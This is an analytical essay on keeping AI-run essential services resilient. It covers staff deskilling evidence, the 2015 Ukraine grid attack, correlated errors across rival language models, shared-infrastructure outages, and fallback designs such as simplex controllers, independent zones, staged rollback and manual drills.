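The researchers also secretly disabled the system that would have warned the pilots of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but they had more trouble understanding what it was. When an altimeter was faulty, all 16 remarked on the problem, but only 11 visibly checked the reading against the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half set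 it off at least four times.

Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight had more stall warnings (a strong correlation of 0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they closely follow what the automation is doing instead of letting their minds wander. That is plausible, but weaker pilots might be worse at both concentrating and handling failures. The study is good evidence of which skills were weak, but it also had no comparison group of pilots who rarely used automation, so it is weaker evidence that automation caused the weakness.

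Manual skills can fade too. *Flying the Needles* (2016) reports a test in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach manually. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. This is compatible with the 747 study, which counted only large deviations and would have missed some loss of skill. For a water utility, the two results suggest that an operator's 20 years of experience may matter less than whether they have run the pumps manually this month.

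Practice has to cover the right things, though. The 747 pilots who sometimes rehearsed puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the others in any of the three failures, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few faults. Because nobody can rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of, Bainbridge recommended teaching operators general strategies for working out what is wrong and letting them control the process by hand for a short time in every shift.

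### Doctors, accountants and programmers

The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from Poland. At the end of 2021, four clinics introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

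The study was observational, so anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed to the fall. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed appointments to see more people from their waiting lists. Their examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The clinics that had found the most adenomas before the change also had the largest falls, as one would expect if their earlier results were partly luck.

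Another reason for doubt is that doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations with the AI's help, a lower share than before they had it. Either the AI helped very little or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the AI and were less motivated and focused without it. That seems more likely than a real loss of ability, since the doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience and the change took only a few months.

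A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used an AI for colonoscopies and then stopped. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before, during and after their use of the AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but it was about the same as at the start once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination.

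The trial cannot rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from about 23%, a fall, to about 31%, a rise. The less experienced doctors were also still learning during their roughly two years in the trial, which could have hidden some forgetting.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were switching between working with and without the AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any harm might therefore fade once the AI is permanently removed. If so, the first hours of an outage would be the most dangerous, because staff would still be used to relying on the AI. Sánchez considers the Polish result a signal that needs further testing, which seems fair given the evidence so far.

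Accounting is a closer parallel to the work of a benefits office. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system that did not involve AI for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

New staff may never learn such tasks. The same article reports a randomised trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task and then took a quiz on what they had learned. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those without, and did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors. One short task is weak evidence about a whole career, but the result fits Bainbridge's worry about the second generation of operators.

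The pilots and doctors in these studies still did much of their work themselves. If a single AI ran essential services, staff would do almost none of the work, so their skills would probably fade more than these results suggest.

### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers opened the breakers at more than 50 substations in Ukraine, and about 225,000 customers of three electricity distributors lost power. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), operators at one company saw the cursors on their screens move as the attackers switched substations off.

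The attackers had also planned ways to hinder the response. They overwrote the software in the devices that carried commands from the control rooms to the breakers, so operators could not switch the power back on remotely. They arranged for the backup power supplies of phone systems and data centres to shut down, wiped computers, and flooded one company's call centre with calls for three hours.

The companies took their control systems offline and sent engineers to operate the substations manually, which restored power within six hours. The control systems took far longer to repair, and staff still could not operate the breakers remotely more than two months later.

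*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the training organisation SANS and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing security information, notes that automation made the Ukrainian power companies attractive targets. The attack was possible because their control rooms could open breakers at many substations remotely, which let an intruder do the same. The companies' older manual equipment limited the damage.

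Without that equipment or people who could use it, the power would have stayed off until someone replaced or bypassed the ruined devices. That could easily have taken days in the middle of winter, though perhaps not two months, since the companies had less reason to hurry once the power was back on.

The speed of a manual takeover also depends on the number of staff. Suppose a crew needs two hours to drive to a substation and restore it. A company with 25 crews can restore 50 substations in four hours, while a company with five crews needs 20 hours. A distributor that had let most of its field staff go because an AI did the switching would still have a manual fallback, but a much slower one.

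The Ukrainian operators knew immediately that something was wrong, because nobody in the room was moving the cursor. If an AI normally did the switching, they might have spent the first few minutes wondering whether there was a good reason to open the breakers.

### When people are too slow or too few

For some tasks, such as balancing electrical load, a human fallback is already useless, because no operator can work through the four steps in time. Bainbridge accepted this and argued that if a process can fail within seconds, its designers must provide a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If they cannot, and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the process. If operators have a few minutes, they can sometimes gain time with a response they have drilled until they can do it without thinking.

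There may also be too few people to take over. Suppose an AI decides 10,000 benefit claims a week and an experienced official can decide 40. Replacing the AI would take 250 officials. An office that kept only 25 would fall another 9,000 claims behind every week. A simple program that repeated each claimant's last payment would do far more good on the first day and leave the officials free to handle new claims.

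So the fallback for many tasks has to be another machine, preferably a much simpler one. A program that repeats last month's payments, for example, works for a month or two, until too many claimants' circumstances have changed. The need for a machine fallback weakens the case for keeping a full manual operation in reserve, but people still have to find the fault, deal with the cases the simple program gets wrong and decide when to turn the AI back on.

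Another objection is that people may be worse at the job than the AI they are supposed to correct. In one randomised trial that Sánchez describes, doctors scored 74% on diagnostic cases without AI and 76% with access to GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Today's models are much stronger. This gap in performance is a good reason for operators to be slow to overrule an AI that is working normally, but it doesn't affect whether they need to be able to run the service when the AI is off.

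### What authorities ask for

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), jointly published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Its four principles are that operators should understand AI's risks and train their staff in them, use AI only where it suits the job better than simpler tools, set up clear governance and testing, and build in oversight and fail-safes.

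The agencies write that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning the physical safety of people and equipment. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. They also advise operators to set thresholds at which a process returns to conventional automation or manual control, and to plan how to bypass or replace an AI that fails. The agencies warn that staff may lose manual skills, and suggest training them to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

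They add that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because the models may be unreliable or invent information. Models have improved a lot in the year since, so this judgement may need revisiting. The advice to keep manual or conventional control as a fallback will hold however good the models become, because a power failure or the loss of a licence can stop even a perfect model from running.

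Human oversight may do less to keep people trained for emergencies than CISA and its partners say, because approving an AI's decisions is not the same as practising making them. Oversight can also add work. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

The advice is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is law. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The supplier must design such a system so that people can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override it, and stop it in a safe state. The organisation using it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These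 duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

It is not entirely clear that they would cover an AI that ran a whole water supply. The Act's definition of a safety component includes one whose failure endangers health, which fits chlorine dosing well. But its preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as parts that protect a system but aren't necessary for it to function, and gives water pressure monitoring as an example. A supplier could argue that an AI running the whole supply is necessary for it to function and so falls outside the rule. A regulator would probably reject that argument, because it would exempt the systems that most need oversight.

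Even where the Act's oversight duty applies, the usefulness of the power to stop an AI depends on how long the service stays safe afterwards. A train can wait safely at a signal for hours, but a water supply with its pumps off is safe only until the reservoirs run low. The duty does not require the utility to keep enough crews to restart the pumps by hand.

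## Does running several different AIs make failures independent?

When operators are too slow or too few to take over, a utility could fall back on a second AI from a different company. It could also run several AIs all the time and act on whatever most of them recommend. Both plans depend on the AIs failing on different occasions, but experiments show that models from rival companies make many of the same mistakes.

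### Three votes on one claim

In 1978, two computer scientists proposed N-version programming as a defence against software bugs. Several teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. All the programs run on every input, and the system acts on the majority's answer. A bug in one program does no harm as long as most of the others get that input right.

Suppose three AI systems each decide whether to approve benefits claims, and each gets 5% of them wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong about a claim is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. Out of 10,000 claims, one system would get 500 wrong, while a majority vote would get about 73 wrong.

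Now suppose the shared-cause fraction is 50%, perhaps because all three systems misread the same badly worded rule. All three are then wrong together on 2.5% of claims. Their other errors are still independent and add only about 0.2 percentage points, so the majority is wrong on about 2.7% of claims, or 269 out of 10,000. Adding two more systems with the same weakness would only lower this to 2.5%, because all five would still make the shared errors.

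In a yes-or-no decision, two systems that are both wrong always agree. When a question has many possible answers, such as how much chlorine to add, independent mistakes will usually differ. The vote then produces no majority, which at least warns the operator that something is wrong.

### Cases that are hard for everyone

Separate systems can fail together even if they share no code and their developers did not copy each other. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) traces this point to Eckhardt and Lee, who argued in the 1980s that independence cannot be assumed. Some inputs are harder than others, and the hard ones tend to be hard for every system.

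Suppose nine in ten benefits claims are simple, and each system gets 1% of those wrong. The rest are complicated, perhaps because the claimant has irregular income from abroad, and each system gets 41% of those wrong. Each system's overall error rate is again 5%. The systems err independently on any particular claim, but two of them are both wrong on 1.7% of all claims, nearly seven times the 0.25% we would get by multiplying 5% by 5%.

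A majority of three is wrong on 3.7% of all claims, so voting barely helps. On the complicated claims, it cuts the error rate only from 41% to 37%. If each system were wrong on 60% of the complicated claims, voting would raise that error rate to 65%.

If θ is the chance that a system errs on a given claim, the chance that two similar systems both err is the average of θ² across claims. That equals the square of the average θ plus the variance of θ, so the two systems fail independently only if every claim is equally hard.

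Littlewood and Miller later extended the argument to systems built by different methods, which may be error-prone on different cases. If the second system were least accurate on a different tenth of the claims, both systems would be wrong on only 0.09% of all claims, which is less than if their errors were independent. A conventional simulation of the pipe network might therefore be a better partner for a language model than another language model.

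### The same mistake in many programs

The best-known test of N-version programming is an experiment that Knight and Leveson published in 1986. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random tests. The programs failed on the same tests significantly more often than independent programs would have.

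Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents. They made 69 attempts using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. As in the original experiment, they kept only programs that passed 200 screening tests, which left 48. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, whereas independent failures would have produced about 115 such cases. Among the 13 programs written in Pascal, there were 419 such cases, compared with fewer than 3 expected under independence.

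Most of the shared failures came from the same geometric error. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs measured the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them is enormous, but a much smaller one would contain them. When programs from two different agent systems both had failures, they failed on exactly the same tests more than half the time.

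Voting still helped. The researchers tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 11,844 of the groups had no failures.

However, much of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 tests. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. More than half the programs never failed, so anyone who could identify one of those would not have needed a vote. Voting was most useful as protection against choosing a bad program, since even the worst group failed only 419 tests.

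A broader experiment reached a similar conclusion, which suggests the earlier result wasn't peculiar to its one geometry-heavy specification. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems in five languages (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*). Groups of three achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and groups of five achieved 44%. When one model wrote the whole group, the figures fell to 27% and 24%. Changing the programming language or the prompt mattered much less than changing the model.

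The gain was small in absolute terms. Average reliability, measured by how often a program or group passed every test for a problem, rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for groups of five. Programs from the best pair of models reached 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 of the best model alone.

The programs also failed together more often on edge cases, such as the largest inputs a problem allows. This is a problem for utilities, which would most want a second opinion during unusual events. Real services may well be harder than these contests, where each problem has a precise specification and one correct behaviour. However, Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models available.

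Failures that look different can also have the same cause. For one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values in the grid were arranged. A utility that compared only the dates of two models' failures could therefore overestimate how independent the models are.

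### When both models are wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Its largest datasets came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Helm, which covered 71 models, the average rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random guessing. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and usually more options per question, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

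The 60% is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not the fraction of their failures that share a cause. Suppose two models each get 500 of 10,000 questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about 25 questions and give the same wrong answer on about 15 of them. If they miss exactly the same 500 questions, they give the same wrong answer on 300. Kim and colleagues' measure is 60% in both cases, although the models share no causes of failure in the first and every failure in the second. Estimating the shared-cause fraction also requires knowing how often both models are wrong.

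The 60% figure shows how often comparing two AIs would miss a mistake they both made. If both are wrong about the chlorine dose, the comparison alerts the operator only if they recommend different doses.

More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for buyers, who want accurate models. But some of the agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key rather than in the models. If the official answer to a question is wrong, the best models will tend to give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

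Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite pattern in programming, where stronger models failed on more distinct sets of tests. The two studies measured different things, so both may be correct. A buyer shouldn't assume that stronger models will fail either more or less independently.

Shared judgement also affects people who go from one organisation to another. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor match for the job, so not all of the rejections were errors. But the result weakens the hope that someone turned down by one authority can simply try another.

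### Questions that every model gets wrong

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the all-wrong rate, the share of cases on which every model in a group errs. If all the models are wrong on the same 5% of cases, any method that picks one of their answers, such as a vote or a router that chooses a model for each question, can be right at most 95% of the time.

Chen gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 companies. All 67 got the same 17 problems wrong, or 5.2%, with a margin of error from about 3% to 8%. Any three of those models would therefore all be wrong on at least 5.2% of the problems. On a set of 63 hard programming problems, 18 models all failed the same five, or 7.9%. A few of these problems may be faulty, and newer models can probably solve some of the others.

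Multiple-choice tests can hide this limit. At least one model correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions. Chen then removed the options from 79 such questions, so the models had to write their own answers. Every model was wrong on 10 of them, or 12.7%. With only four options, a model that doesn't know the answer sometimes guesses correctly, and among dozens of models one nearly always does. Working out why the pressure has dropped in a district is much more like answering without options.

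A panel of five language models marked the written answers, and the models may have made some of the same mistakes. The jump from zero to 10 still seems too large for marking errors alone to explain.

Comparing models two at a time cannot show how often all of them are wrong on the same question. In both groups in this table, each model gets two of the four questions wrong, and each pair of models is wrong together on exactly one.

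| Question | Wrong in the first group | Wrong in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A |
| 2 | A and C | B |
| 3 | B and C | C |
| 4 | None | A, B and C |

In the first group, at least one model answers each question correctly, so a perfect router would get all four right. In the second group, it could get only three. A majority vote would get one question right in the first group and three in the second. A utility that plans to use a vote should therefore also measure how often the majority is wrong, ideally on its own past decisions.

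Real routers fall far short of a perfect one. On an easier mix of questions, Chen's best single model was right 92.3% of the time, and a perfect router would have reached 96.7%. A router that learned from the wording of the questions closed only about a tenth of that gap. Another, which used GPT-5 Mini to choose, sent every question to the same model. A question's wording apparently does little to predict which model will be right when good models disagree.

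### When a vote loses to its best member

A majority vote among models can also be less accurate than the best model alone. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

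The researchers blame correlated errors for the poor result, but unequal ability probably contributed too. The weakest model scored 57.7%, and its vote counted as much as Gemini's. The majority still beat 11 of the 15 models. A benefits office that couldn't tell which model was best would do better with the vote than with a model picked at random, but an office that had tested them all would choose Gemini.

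Chen's results support both explanations. Across 455 groups of three models, the majority vote averaged 2 percentage points below the group's best member on easier questions and 10 points below on harder ones. When Chen instead used models of similar ability, three different models scored about 2.7 points higher than three attempts by the best one.

Some failures come from missing or faulty inputs rather than from how the models reason. One of the five questions that every model missed in the Colombian study concerned a government resolution whose text the prompt did not include. Voting among models cannot supply information that none of them has. Similarly, if three AIs read the same pressure sensor and it is stuck at a normal reading, they will probably all report that the pressure is normal.

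Agreement between repeated answers from one model is weak evidence that the answer is right, too. In Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1, now an old model, answered each of a set of hard science questions 50 times. When at least 80% of the answers agreed, the majority was wrong 48% of the time. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that AI agents can reinforce one another's errors, so agreement may be less informative if models discuss a case first. A utility that wants separate opinions should collect them before any model sees another's answer.

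A utility should also choose its second model for how differently it behaves, because a different brand name is little guarantee of that. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by compressing samples of their writing together. If two samples share many patterns, the combined file is smaller. On separate tests, even the pairs that differed most on this measure shared more errors than chance would produce, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs. The relationship is modest, so a utility could use the measure to draw up a shortlist but would still need to test each pair on cases from its own work.

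### What rival models share underneath

Models that reason differently can still go down at the same time if they depend on the same building. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but it is unusual for all three services to go down at once.

The companies gave different explanations, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem for Claude's errors, and OpenAI blamed a routing error.

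Although Anthropic competes with SpaceXAI, it rents all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, one of SpaceX's data centres, according to ITPro. The rent is $1.25 billion a month, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Colossus 1 is in Memphis, so the same outage may well have affected both Grok and Claude. Nobody has confirmed this, and SpaceXAI did not name the partners. There is even less evidence linking OpenAI's routing error to Memphis.

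ITPro also mentions a theory that users left Grok and Claude for ChatGPT and overloaded it. That is unproven too, but this kind of overload is a real danger for backups. If a hundred utilities use one AI supplier and share the same fallback, all hundred will switch to the fallback within minutes of the first supplier failing. Unless the fallback has reserved capacity for them, the first failure could cause another, as happened with the overloaded pumps.

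Such a morning would be unusual if outages were independent. Notebookcheck reports that over 90 days ChatGPT was available 99.64% of the time and Claude's website 99.4%. At those rates, ChatGPT would be down for about 32 hours a year and Claude for about 53, but if their outages were independent, both would be down together for only 11 minutes a year. A half-hour overlap would equal nearly three years of expected joint downtime.

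The overlap on 3 September was probably at least that long for some customers. Duke University's *AI* (2026) first reported trouble with OpenAI's models in its incident log, then added at 11:29 a.m. that Claude was having problems too. At 12:34 p.m. it reported that Claude was working again while OpenAI was still recovering. A single incident can't establish how often outages coincide, but it is a good reason to ask both suppliers where their models run.

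The software that connects a utility to its models can also be a shared weakness. Both Chen and the Colombian researchers reached their models through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one connection. If a utility reached three models that way, a failure at OpenRouter would cut off all three.

### What a second model buys

A second model helps most with outages. The utility can usually see that the first model has stopped, and it needs only one that works, so the mistakes the two would share don't reduce this benefit. The benefit is still large if the models share some hosting. If a tenth of ChatGPT's 32 hours of outages also hit Claude, a customer able to use either would be without both for a little over three hours a year.

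A second model can serve as a backup only if it is ready to take over. Besides signing a contract with a second supplier, the utility has to connect the model to the pumps, set its alert thresholds, test it regularly and reserve enough computing capacity to run it in an emergency.

A second supplier also protects against a cut-off, unless the same event stops both. The US order of June 2026 named two Anthropic models, so a customer with a tested OpenAI model could have switched that evening. An order covering every American AI company would have stopped both. A utility outside the United States might therefore want a second model that comes from another country or runs on the utility's own computers. A tested alternative also helps the utility negotiate if its first supplier tries to raise the price, because the utility has already paid much of the cost of switching.

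A second model helps much less with wrong judgements. If two of the systems from the benefits example are each wrong on 5% of claims, and half of those errors are shared, they disagree on about 487 of 10,000 claims. If an official reviews those and always decides correctly, the number of mistakes falls from 500 to 256. Both systems give the same wrong answer on the remaining 256, so nobody has a reason to check them. The second system would also miss these errors if it heard appeals against the first.

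That is still a worthwhile improvement if officials have time for the extra reviews. But adding more models with the same weakness would leave most of the remaining mistakes undetected. To catch them, the office would need evidence that did not depend on the models' judgement. For example, officials could take a random sample of approved and rejected claims and decide them again from the original documents. Similarly, a water utility could take chlorine samples by hand.

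## Which designs keep coordination without a single point of failure?

Choosing models carefully reduces mistakes, but a utility can also limit the harm each one does. In most designs for this, an AI coordinates the service on ordinary days, and simpler controls close to the equipment can keep the service running without it.

A city of 400,000 people might have a water utility that uses one AI to plan pumping, set chlorine doses, handle complaints and shut off customers who don't pay. The city has four zones, each with its own treatment works, pumps and reservoir. Large pipes connect the zones so they can supply one another.

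### Zones that can run alone

Normally, the AI runs the four zones as one network. If one zone loses pressure, its neighbours can close the valves on their connecting pipes and rely on their own works and reservoirs, so a burst main there doesn't drain the other three. Power engineers use the same idea in microgrids, which can disconnect from the main grid and run on their own generators.

Zones protect against cascades but do little about a common-mode failure in software that all four share. *GURU* (2026), a proposal for using AI agents in mission-critical engineering, notes that the main concern about shared failures in nuclear plants' digital controls is a fault common to every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs. The city could buy one make of local controller for two zones and a different make for the others, but it would then need spare parts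 and training for both.

Keeping the zones apart all the time would be wasteful. Suppose there are four zones and demand in each peaks at 1 million litres an hour, but at different times, so the whole city never needs more than 3.4 million. Separate zones would need equipment for 4 million, nearly 18% more. Leaving the valves between them open on ordinary days avoids some of this extra capacity, though each zone still needs enough to get through an emergency alone, perhaps at lower pressure.

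An isolated zone also can't get help from others. Texas runs its own electricity grid with few links to the rest of the country, so it could import little power during the extreme cold of February 2021. More than 4.5 million homes lost power. *Strategy for Cyber-Physical Resilience* (2024), by the US president's council of science advisers (PCAST), cites a later study which found that the grid came close to a cascading failure that would have shut it down for weeks or months.

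A zone that disconnects early saves its own water but takes its spare supply away from neighbours who may need it, so the utility has to decide beforehand when a zone may disconnect.

### A simple controller in reserve

In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha described the simplex architecture, a way to use software that nobody can fully verify. It pairs a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers have verified, and a monitor switches to the simple one when the system nears the edge of its safe range.

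Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with an example in which a fast sorting program is too complicated to verify, but a slow one has been proved correct. The fast program can rearrange the list but can't add, delete or change anything in it, so it is easy to check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the system uses the slow program instead, so the answer is always right and usually arrives quickly.

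A controller's commands are harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether a command is the best one. The monitor can still test whether the simple controller could recover from the resulting state, and reject the command if it couldn't. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight software is supposed to stay within the range that a second controller can handle, using rules from the older 747 that engineers had understood for decades.

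For one of the city's zones, the simple controller could be a program that turns on every pump when the reservoir gets low. Suppose the zone must keep 2 million litres for fighting fires, customers use at most 1 million an hour, and the pumps deliver 1.5 million an hour but take 30 minutes to start. The monitor checks the level every six minutes. In the worst case, the reservoir loses 100,000 litres before the next check and another 500,000 while the pumps start. The monitor should therefore take over at 2.6 million litres, and above that level the AI can schedule the pumps freely.

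*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a design of this kind always chooses a safe action under three conditions: the check never approves an unsafe action, the system starts in a state from which the simple controller can keep it safe indefinitely, and events stay within the limits the engineers assumed. A burst main that raised the outflow to 2 million litres an hour would break the third condition. The reservoir would fall below the fire reserve before the pumps started and keep falling afterwards.

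A simple backup can also be a better use of money than several complex ones. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a University of Illinois slide set based on Sha's slides, gives a program's chance of running for time t without failing as e^(−λt), where λ is its failure rate. Sha assumed in a 2001 paper that this rate rises with the program's complexity and falls with the effort spent building it. Suppose one complex controller built with the whole budget has a 90% chance of lasting a year. Three versions built with a third of the budget each would have a 73% chance each, and the chance that a majority of them last the year would be only 82%. If the utility instead spent a tenth of the budget on a backup one tenth as complex, and the rest on the main controller, the chance that at least one of the two lasts the year would be 99%. This assumes that the two fail independently and that the switch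 between them never fails.

Switching also causes problems. If the simple controller refilled the reservoir to 2.7 million litres and handed it back, the AI might drain it to 2.6 million again, and the pumps would keep starting and stopping. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues tested the design with neural networks on a pendulum and a small rover in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). The fallback worked, but they warn that alternating between controllers can make a system unstable. A common remedy is to leave a gap between the two thresholds, for example by handing control back only at 4 million litres.

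A backup may also be too cautious. Bansal and colleagues say that in an earlier design for self-driving cars, the safety layer could only bring the car to a full stop, which could badly hurt performance even when the AI had made no mistake. In their version, the safety layer first reports which limit the AI broke and lets the AI try again.

Some dangers build up slowly. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most such checks cover immediate safety, such as avoiding a collision, and not whether the vehicle can still complete its trip. Similarly, an AI could choose a safe chlorine dose every hour and still run out of chlorine two days before the next delivery, so the monitor should also check how much chlorine is left.

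None of this requires access to the AI's inner workings, so the utility could use simplex with a supplier's closed model. *ADMITBench* (2026) describes a version for this case. The AI could still help with unusual problems. *From Detection to Action* (2026) proposes that language models write plans for recovering from faults, while ordinary software checks each plan against the plant's operating limits and switches to a safe fallback if no plan passes.

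### Separating operation, monitoring and complaints

A simple program can check a reservoir level, but it can't check whether a refund is fair. The utility needs to divide the work to catch unfair decisions and mistakes in what the AI senses. One system would run the pumps, another would monitor the water with its own sensors, and a separate organisation or office would hear complaints and have the authority to reverse decisions.

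The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline is a good argument for keeping operations separate from billing. Criminals locked the company's billing systems, and the operators shut down 5,500 miles of pipeline that still worked. PCAST attributes the shutdown partly to fear and a poor understanding of how the system fitted together. Separate computers would not have been enough, because the staff also had to know that they could keep pumping while billing was down.

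Separating the systems gives up some coordination. Billing records can help find leaks, and complaints about brown water are useful to whoever sets the pumps. The utility can keep most of this benefit by letting the systems send each other information but not commands. The billing system could then report that a house has used three times its normal amount of water, but could not shut the house's valve.

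Old equipment may make separation difficult. In *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026), John Strand, who owns a security company, says that operators sometimes can't isolate decades-old systems without serious disruption. A new water works could be built with separate systems, but an old one might have to wait for its next major refit.

### Staged updates with rollback

The utility can install each new version of the AI in one zone first, keep the old version ready, and go back to it if something goes wrong. This catches faults that show up quickly, as CrowdStrike's did, but is much less likely to catch rare ones. If a fault would disrupt a zone on one day in a hundred, a week's trial has a 7% chance of revealing it, and a three-month trial has a 60% chance. A trial in a wet winter will not reveal a fault that appears only in droughts, although engineers can also test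 the new version on records of past droughts.

A longer trial also leaves the other zones without the update for longer, which is dangerous if the update fixes a security flaw. With the simple controller ready to take over if the update fails, the utility can spread an urgent update faster. According to Nesti and colleagues, researchers first proposed simplex partly so that engineers could safely test new controllers and update running systems.

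Rollback restores the software, but it can't bring back water that has drained away or warn people who have already drunk overdosed water. It also works only if the supplier keeps running the old version, so the utility should require this in the contract.

### Local agents and a second supplier

The city could use an agent in each zone and a lead agent that sets common goals, instead of one AI that sends every command. Experiments with AI teams suggest that clear priorities or a lead can recover much of the coordination that separate agents lose. Each evening, the lead might publish a plan with each zone's target reservoir level for every hour of the next day. If the lead stops, the agents can follow the last plan until it runs out, which gives engineers a day to fix the lead.

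This works only if the agents can reject a bad plan. If the lead agent orders all four reservoirs emptied, it is as dangerous as a single AI unless something in each zone enforces a minimum water level. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes a distributed form of simplex in which every agent has its own safety check and the system's safety follows from how the local guarantees combine. Four agents that run the same model will still make the same mistakes.

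To be able to replace its AI supplier, the utility needs open interfaces. It should own the names of its valves and the format of its readings, and send all commands through software that any supplier's AI can use. A second supplier could then make plans every night without carrying them out, and run one zone for a week every few months. The utility would find out what breaks before it had to switch. But the common interface would become a shared weakness, so each zone should be able to work without it.

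### Running without the AI on purpose

Backups tend to fail silently. Suppose a standby controller develops a hidden fault once every four years on average, and only a test reveals it. It would be out of order about 1% of the time with monthly tests and about 12% of the time with yearly tests. After ten years without a test, there is a 92% chance that it won't work.

Drills test the backup and keep staff in practice. The city could run one zone without its AI for a day each month, and all four at once twice a year. It would pay for extra staff and for electricity that the AI would have bought more cheaply. Many operators seem far from ready for a long outage. The IT Nerd cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours.

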